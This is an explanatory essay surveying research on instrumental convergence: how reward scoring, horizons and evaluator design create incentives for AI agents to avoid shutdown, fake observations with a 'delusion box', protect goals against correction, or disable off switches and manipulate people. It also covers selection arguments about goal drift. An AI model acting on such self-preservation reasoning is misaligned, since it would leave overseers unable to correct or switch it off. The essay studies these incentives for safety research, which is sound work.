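An agent that minimises a harm receives a negative reward for each unit of it, so a programmer who scores the end state at zero gives the agent a reason to end. That is a mistake if the harm continues afterwards. Pollution from the agent's own machinery stops when the agent does, so zero is the right score. But suppose a disease causes 10 units of harm per step without the agent and 4 with it. Ending should then score −10 per step, and the agent should continue. If the programmer scores the end state at zero, the agent compares −4 with 0 and stops treating its patients.

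With the correct scoring, the gap is 6 units per step, so the total gap grows with the horizon, as it does for any positive stream. A minimising goal can therefore produce as strong a survival drive as a maximising one. The drive ends if the agent can permanently eradicate the disease, although the agent may then keep guarding against its return.

An agent may need to gain control first even when its goal sounds like surrender. Turner considered an agent trained to play the computer game StarCraft II and penalized for every resource it holds at the end. He expected it to throw its resources away and not care whether it lost. A reader objected that in a contest to hold the fewest resources, the agent would want to cripple its opponent before spending down, so that the opponent couldn't interfere. Turner agreed that some such games would reward control, and said he had assumed an opponent with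 fixed behaviour. Another commenter pointed to a chess variant in which each side tries to get itself checkmated. The first half of the game resembles ordinary chess, because a player needs a dominant position to force the other side's moves. Similarly, an agent that wants to be off has reason to disable anyone who would keep switching it back on.

### Evaluators that score whole histories

In the theorems about shuffled rewards described earlier, the reward function assigns a number to each state. Turner later asked what happens when the evaluator scores a whole history instead. He imagined an agent that watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel per step. If its first action is to flip the first pixel, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect what it observes. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps control until the episode ends.

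With an image of 100 by 100 pixels and an episode of 50 steps, an agent that survives can produce 10¹⁹⁶ different sequences of observations, while a dead agent can produce only one. If the evaluator gives each sequence its own value, at least 10¹⁹⁶ arrangements of the values favour surviving for each one that favours dying, not counting ties.

Now suppose the evaluator scores actions as well as observations. The dead agent can still choose which pixel to flip on each of the remaining 49 steps, although nothing happens when it does. It therefore also has 10¹⁹⁶ possible histories, and the evaluator may value each differently. By the same swapping argument as for state rewards, as many goals now favour dying as surviving, so the tendency to survive disappears. The best behaviour for a typical goal of this kind looks like random twitching.

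A two-by-two-pixel image illustrates the effect of the horizon. The table gives the share of random goals for which the surviving action is better than the fatal one, assuming each thing the evaluator distinguishes has an independent value.

| Steps in the episode | Actions and observations | Observations only | Permanent final state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 99.6% | 89% |
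| 50 | 50% | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ | 89% |

The number of observation sequences quadruples with each step, while the number of possible final images soon stops growing. An evaluator that scores only the final image therefore has far fewer surviving outcomes to prefer over death. Turner's figure for the last column, 16 in 17 (94%), counts all sixteen possible images, but only eight are reachable at the final step because each step flips exactly one pixel.

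Chess programs show a related effect of looking further ahead. Beal and Smith found that when a program evaluates positions at random, deeper searches consistently beat shallower ones. A move that leads to many positions has more chances of leading to one with a high random score, so the deeper search favours moves that keep its pieces mobile, and mobility happens to be useful in chess. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing a random evaluator with a longer horizon. It supports the idea that long horizons favour open options, though in chess having options and surviving usually go together.

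### When the tendency returns

The even split depends on letting a dead agent keep choosing actions, but under Martin and colleagues' definition, a dead agent takes no further actions. The fatal choice then leads to a single history, as shutting down did in the marker example. An evaluator that scores both actions and observations would therefore favour survival as heavily as one that scores only observations. Turner's result is correct for his model, but it applies to a real shutdown only if the evaluator distinguishes between actions that a switched-off agent might have "taken".

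The tendency also disappears if each observation includes a record of the agent's last action, because scoring observations is then the same as scoring both observations and actions. It returns when the evaluator ignores the recorded actions. Adding a record of actions to a realistic goal wouldn't solve the problem, because the even split is a count over all possible goals of this kind. That count still includes goals that depend only on results in the world, and those favour survival as strongly as before.

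Real goals also have much less freedom than goals that can give every state or history its own value. Designers reward features, such as points scored or ore collected, so Turner counted settings of the weights on features. In one small grid, two permanent states lie to the left of the start and three to the right, which guarantees only that at least half of the arrangements of state rewards favour going right. If rewards depend only on the shape marked on each state, with one shape on the left and two on the right, the guarantee rises to two thirds. But features can also weaken the tendency. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", half of the settings favour staying alive and half favour dying, whatever the number of states.

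In StarCraft, Turner expected an agent with a positive weight on any resource to gather that resource and stay in the game. Suppose each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. With one resource, the agent would then stay in the game under half of the possible goals, and with five, under 97% of them. Designers seldom choose weights at random, but they usually give an agent something positive to pursue.

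In 2023 Turner added a warning to several of these posts. He still considered the mathematics correct, but he called one post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it treats a reward function as the agent's goal. He argued that reward in training mainly determines how the learning algorithm updates the agent, which is a separate question from what the agent ends up pursuing. The warning is fair and applies equally to the zero point. Subtracting 1 from every reward during training may teach an agent to end its episodes early without giving it the goal of ending.

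A designer who could write the evaluator directly could score histories in a way that removes the incentive to resist shutdown. One proposal from the discussion of Turner's posts scores a history at zero if the agent ever disables its off switch, and otherwise scores it by its final state. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one still deters the agent as the horizon grows, because it cancels everything the agent could gain by staying on. Turner considered it a hack because it rules out only one kind of action, and an agent could still manipulate people into leaving the switch alone. It also requires every final state to be worth more than zero. An agent that expected a final state worth −5 could raise its score to zero by disabling the switch.

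## What is preserved, and whether selection favours it

A farmer's robot tends an orchard and picks one crate of apples per step. An evaluator that counts crates may favour "persistence" in four senses: the robot keeps running, something keeps pursuing the robot's goal, successors take over that goal, or the orchard stays alive. These usually occur together, but some can occur without the others.

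| What happens | This robot | Its goal | A successor with the goal | The orchard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newer robot with the same instructions takes over | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Someone reprograms the robot to mow lawns, and the trees die | Kept | Lost | None | Lost |
| Fire kills the trees, and the robot goes on looking for apples | Kept | Kept | None | Lost |
| The robot breaks down, and the trees thrive without it | Lost | Lost | None | Kept |

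A longer horizon can lead an agent to end itself. Suppose the robot can turn its own parts into a better robot. The work takes 50 steps, during which nobody picks apples, and the new robot then picks two crates per step instead of one. Over T steps, the old robot would pick T crates and the new one 2(T − 50), so without discounting the old robot dismantles itself if the horizon is longer than 100 steps. With discounting and an endless future, it does so if γ⁵⁰ is more than one half, which means γ is above about 0.986.

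The robot's choice depends heavily on how the goal is worded. If the evaluator counts only crates that this particular robot picks, the replacement is worth nothing and the robot keeps going at every horizon. The choice also depends on how likely the successor is to share the goal. If the chance is 60%, and a successor without the goal would pick nothing, replacement is better only when the horizon exceeds 300 steps. If the chance is 50% or less, no horizon is long enough.

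A goal that passes through many successors can be corrupted at each handover. If the chance of corruption is 1% per handover, the goal will last about 100 handovers on average, however reliable the machines are. A patient evaluator therefore has reason to protect the copying process as well as the current machine.

Richard Hollerith applied the same reasoning to himself. Looking back on his years of loyalty to goal system zero, he wrote, "I did not assign any intrinsic value to my life or my self." He valued his life only because it was useful to the goal.

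### The delusion box

An agent can also preserve itself while no longer pursuing what its designers wanted. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared four kinds of agent modelled on AIXI. Each agent can program a "delusion box", a device between it and the world, to change what it observes.

| Agent | What it counts | Which future steps count | What it does with the box |
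|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward between 0 and 1 at each step | The next m steps, equally | Sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | A single 1 when it observes success | All steps, with the weight halving at each | Fakes the observations that show success |
| Prediction-seeking | A 1 for each correct prediction | The next m steps, equally | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it has learned about its world | Only the step m steps ahead | Avoids constant use |

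The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will start using the box, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box existing. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. The goal-seeking agent can need far less evidence because it values reaching its goal quickly. If it could fake success in 3 steps and would need 10 to achieve it honestly, a probability of 1/128 is enough.

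Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by storing each agent's code in the world, where other things can read and overwrite it. They compared these agents with a survival agent, which scores 1 for every step on which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argued that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like this survival agent, because it can set its reward to 1 at every step while its code is intact but gets 0 if something overwrites the code. Its total reward is therefore the number of steps on which it survives.

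The argument covers a special case in which the agent's code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the reward to 0. The agent must also be able to fake its reward while still observing the world accurately, so that it can see threats coming. The exact equivalence holds for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expected a learning agent to become similar over time, but they presented their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems.

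The zero reward after replacement is essential. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the agent would have no reason to avoid being overwritten. As with AIXI and shifted rewards, whether the agent avoids an ending depends on the score that follows it.

The result also doesn't depend on an infinite horizon. The reward-seeking agent counts only the next m steps, although Ring and Orseau said their discussion also holds for more general horizons. In the 100-or-1 choice, a short-sighted agent ends because the lump is worth more than the stream. In Ring and Orseau's setup, reward is at most 1 per step and the box already gives 1, so no lump could make ending the better choice. A longer horizon makes the agent respond to more distant threats. For example, it can start preparing for a danger 500 steps away if m is 1,000, but ignores it if m is 100.

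Protection also doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the delusion box supplies that reward whatever the agent does in the world. The shield discussed earlier halved the agent's reward at each step, but an agent with a delusion box can devote all its outward actions to defence.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because they must replace their view of the world to deceive themselves. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe place, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeker also tries to stay intact, because it needs its intelligence to learn, but an intact agent that learns nothing scores badly. Ring and Orseau therefore concluded that it can't be reduced to a survival agent, and recommended it as a design for general AI. It may well be harder to fool, but it could still be unsafe for people who get in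 the way of its research.

Even a pure survival agent can make mistakes about survival. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it chooses a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers this world likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless or even useful for survival.

### Judging the future by today's goal

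An agent might rewrite its goal instead of faking its observations. Omohundro argued that a rational agent would protect its goal, because a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that whether an agent does so depends on how it evaluates its future.

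Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that enters moves as text and discovers a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Suppose it now earns 0.6 per step at chess and would earn only 0.1, by its original measure, if it stopped caring about the game. With γ at 0.99, the three agents they define would value the options as follows.

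| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that the change won't affect its play | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking the change in its play into account | 60 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps playing chess. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present utility function. They prove that every later version of such an agent will still act optimally by the original goal.

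A hedonistic agent that has given itself a perfect score may care only about surviving to keep getting it. Everitt and colleagues also allow for a milder outcome, in which the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open when each outcome occurs. It probably depends again on how the agent scores being shut down. If a score of "always 1" also covers the steps after shutdown, the agent loses nothing by being shut down.

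For the realistic agent, goal preservation follows the same arithmetic as survival. Suppose it earns 1 unit per step, and someone offers it 100 units, measured by its current goal, to accept a new goal under which it will produce nothing it now values. As in the 100-or-1 choice, it accepts if γ is below 0.99 and refuses if γ is above, so a longer horizon makes it less willing to give up its goal.

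"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If the designers made a mistake in that goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also rewrite itself to stop learning about its goal, or to stop exploring, if it expects either activity to lower its score.

The theorem doesn't cover every way of cheating either. The chess agent could keep its goal and alter the program that reports the results, which is what the delusion box represents. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each self-modification would do and that the world doesn't react to changes inside the agent, though in practice it might. If operators were about to switch off every agent that wanted paperclips, a paperclip maximiser could get more paperclips by adopting a different goal that happened to produce a few.

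### Marian and the blue wall

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The case for instrumental convergence appeals only to means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to agents with almost any ends.

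In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she held at the time, because she worked towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

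In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses the button. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it, just like buying the paint.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. In their view, means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it has now, if it will no longer have that goal when it fails. Southan added in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. The paper claims only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational, and doesn't predict that AI systems will do so.

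Another commenter expressed the disagreement as two ways of adding up value. Let V₀ be the agent's values today and V₁, V₂ and so on its values at later steps, and let w(t) be the state of the world at step t. An agent can score a future by

V₀(w(0)) + V₀(w(1)) + V₀(w(2)) + …

or by

V₀(w(0)) + V₁(w(1)) + V₂(w(2)) + …

An agent that maximises the upper sum protects its values, while one that maximises the lower sum would replace them with values that are easy to satisfy, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan rejected both descriptions. On his account, abandoning a goal needn't satisfy anything, but it leaves no goal that could go unmet. An abandoned goal produces no failures at any later step, so lengthening the horizon gives the agent no further reason to keep it.

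The critic has the better case if the evaluator ranks whole futures when the agent chooses. Such an evaluator uses the upper sum and counts the unpainted wall as a loss, whatever Marian wants by then. Southan and colleagues do show that evaluating this way is an extra assumption, which doesn't follow just from the idea of taking means to one's ends. Southan accepted that people may well build AI systems with values that lead the systems to preserve those values, partly because human values are like this. But a prediction based on this depends on which agents people build, so it covers fewer agents than Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

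The same reasoning seems to apply to survival. A switched-off agent has no goals either, so by the timing argument an agent would not be irrational to let someone switch it off. People who find that conclusion implausible have a reason to doubt the argument about goals too.

### What selection leaves behind

Survivors can come to dominate a population even if none of them plans ahead. Suppose a population starts with a million careless agents, which have a hazard rate of 1% per step, and a thousand careful ones, which have a hazard rate of 0.1%. After about 763 steps, the two groups are the same size. After 2,000 steps, about 135 careful agents remain and almost certainly no careless ones. No agent has changed its values or extended its horizon, and only the observer who counts the survivors after 2,000 steps is using a long one.

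In the earlier arguments, a patient evaluator chooses survival because of what it can do with the extra time. Selection can preserve an agent like that, but it can also preserve one that values nothing beyond the next step and happens to be well protected, so a survivor's values may have nothing to do with why it survived.

Jamie Freestone goes further and treats self-perpetuation as the only final goal. He points to bacteria that live inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid and glow only when enough of them gather there. The light hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria. On Freestone's view, the bacteria's apparent goal of glowing exists only because it helps them and their genes to continue. He expects the same of AI. On his account, a paperclip maximiser must put staying in existence before making paperclips, or it will not make any.

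Freestone admits that his central claim, that things which don't perpetuate themselves tend to disappear, is tautological. It implies that surviving agents had some way of surviving, but not that they valued survival. An agent must exist to make paperclips, but that doesn't make existence its goal, for the reason Yudkowsky gave against Roko.

Whether selection favours a survival drive also depends on what it acts on. Software persists mainly because people copy it. If they copy programs that shut down when told to and delete those that resist, selection favours accepting shutdown. A design may then spread across the world even if each running copy lasts only a few minutes. In the orchard example, the successors persist because no individual robot resists shutdown. The result would be different if programs could copy themselves without permission.

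### Can a paperclip maximiser keep up?

Some writers conclude that selection will eventually remove any goal other than survival or intelligence. This conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve its goal. In Arbital's example, an alien pays a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could work it out too.

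*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an earlier essay, argues that an AI's initial goal, such as making paperclips, is an overhead, so an AI that drops it will get better at existing and displace its rivals. The essay compares the initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, because it may last a long time but won't return once it is lost.

In April 2026, the LessWrong essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* revived the argument. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible, and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind to humans. But it rejects the expectation that a system which improves itself and competes with others will keep a crude goal it picked up in training. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, the essay predicts that the winners will increasingly value intelligence itself. Roko had proposed that people adopt useful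 means as their ends, whereas the essay expects this change to result from selection.

The essay's main reason is that a crude goal takes a lot of work to maintain. As the agent's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms. It must also reject changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that don't have to do this work.

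The size of this burden depends on whether the paperclip maximiser makes paperclips now or later. Suppose a rival reinvests everything and grows by 3% per step, while the maximiser uses a tenth of its growth for paperclips and so grows by 2.7%. After 1,000 steps, the rival is about 18 times as large. But a patient maximiser can postpone the paperclips and reinvest everything too. If translation alone slows its growth to 2.997%, the rival is only 3% larger after 1,000 steps and takes about 100,000 steps to become 18 times as large.

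Selection of this kind therefore works mainly against impatience, and only weakly against particular goals. It also brings back the problem of the infinite limit, because a patient paperclip maximiser has a reason to keep postponing its paperclips as long as the race continues. An observer could hardly tell it apart from an agent whose only goal is growth.

The essay describes the possibility of an early victory as the crux of the dispute. An agent with a crude goal may need to win only once, because no rivals would then be left to select against it. The reply is that such an agent would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats, all of which require intelligence. That is true, but needing intelligence for these tasks does not give the agent a reason to value it above paperclips.

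The essay also cites humans, whose urge to explore the next valley grew into a wish to map the cosmic microwave background. This suggests that goals can broaden as minds become more capable, but the evidence comes from one species that never had direct control over its own motives. The essay says it would count against its view if models kept their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changed, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence.

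A commenter offered ants as a counterexample. Ants are very successful without being clever, and the commenter suggested that tiny programs that need few resources to copy themselves, and that pick up useful tricks from one another, might likewise overwhelm a few very intelligent agents. The essayist replied that ants aren't competing with humans to control the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This reply shifts the question from which agents persist, something ants have done very well, to which agents gain the most control.

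Other readers doubted that anyone held the view the author was attacking, since people on the forum had long discussed how an agent's goals might change with its understanding. One asked why an agent that valued intelligence couldn't value other things as well. The author replied to critics by restating the central claim that the distinction between useful drives and final goals breaks down under open-ended selection. The essay gives reasons to expect that surviving agents would be capable, but it doesn't show that they would stop wanting anything else.

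### Firms that pay out too much

Milton Friedman, and more cautiously Armen Alchian, argued in the 1950s that competition drives out firms that don't maximise profits, so economists can treat the survivors as though they did. But in the mathematical model in Dutta and Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), a firm that maximises profits is certain to fail eventually, while many other firms have a chance of lasting for ever.

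In the model, a firm starts with some capital and adds random earnings that are positive on average. The owner decides how much money to take out and when. If the capital reaches zero, the firm is bankrupt. "Profit" means the expected discounted total of the money the owner takes out.

Capital protects a firm against a run of losses, but each extra unit protects it less than the last. A profit-maximising owner therefore lets capital build up to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Because capital never exceeds that level, a long enough run of losses can always wipe it out, and such a run eventually occurs.

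The effect of patience is easy to calculate in the simplest version, where the owner can't influence earnings. Suppose earnings average 1 unit per year, with a variance of 10.

| Discount rate per year | Capital above which the owner pays out everything | Expected life of a firm starting at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 units | 43 years |
| 1% | 28.2 units | About 1,370 years |
| 0.1% | 52.6 units | About 184,000 years |

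In the model, a more patient owner keeps a larger reserve and the firm lasts far longer, which supports the link between long horizons and survival. But at any discount rate above zero, the firm's expected life is finite and its chance of surviving forever is zero. As the rate approaches zero, the payout level rises without limit, so the owner waits longer and longer to take money out.

A firm can do better at surviving by following a cruder rule. If it has y units of capital and pays out w units per year, which is less than its average earnings m, its chance of lasting for ever is

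1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s),

where s is the variance of its earnings. A firm that starts with 28.2 units and pays out 0.9 per year has a 43% chance. At a discount rate of 1%, its payouts are worth about 71 units, compared with 100 for the profit-maximising firm. If it pays out only 0.5 per year, its chance rises to 94%, but the payouts are worth about 48. The owner needn't care about survival at all, since a habit of modest payouts is enough.

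Dutta and Radner also found that investors would fund such firms if some firms are productive enough to offer the market return without maximising profits. But if competitors could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would fund only profit-maximisers.

Even if new profit-maximising firms keep starting, their share of all firms tends to zero as immortal firms accumulate. Suppose 100 profit-maximisers start every year and last 43 years on average, so that about 4,300 exist at any time. If one other new firm per year turns out to be immortal, the immortals catch up after about 4,300 years and outnumber the profit-maximisers ten to one after 43,000. Over any period that matters to an investor, the profit-maximisers could still be the majority.

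The model supports the general selection argument, since the firms that remain are those with a way of lasting. It gives less support to the idea that selection rewards whoever pursues a goal most effectively. The profit-maximisers are the best at pursuing their goal, and they disappear because they pursue it. Surviving firms keep money that a profit-maximiser would have paid out, and their capital tends to grow without limit.

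The result may not carry over to agents that compete for the same resources. In the main model, firms compete for investors but not for customers, and nobody takes over a firm that hoards capital. Dutta and Radner thought the threat of takeover could limit hoarding. Their early work on competition for customers suggested that profit-maximisers would not be certain either to outlast other firms or to fail. In some other economic models, market selection favours profit-maximisers, so which firms survive depends on how they compete as well as for how long.
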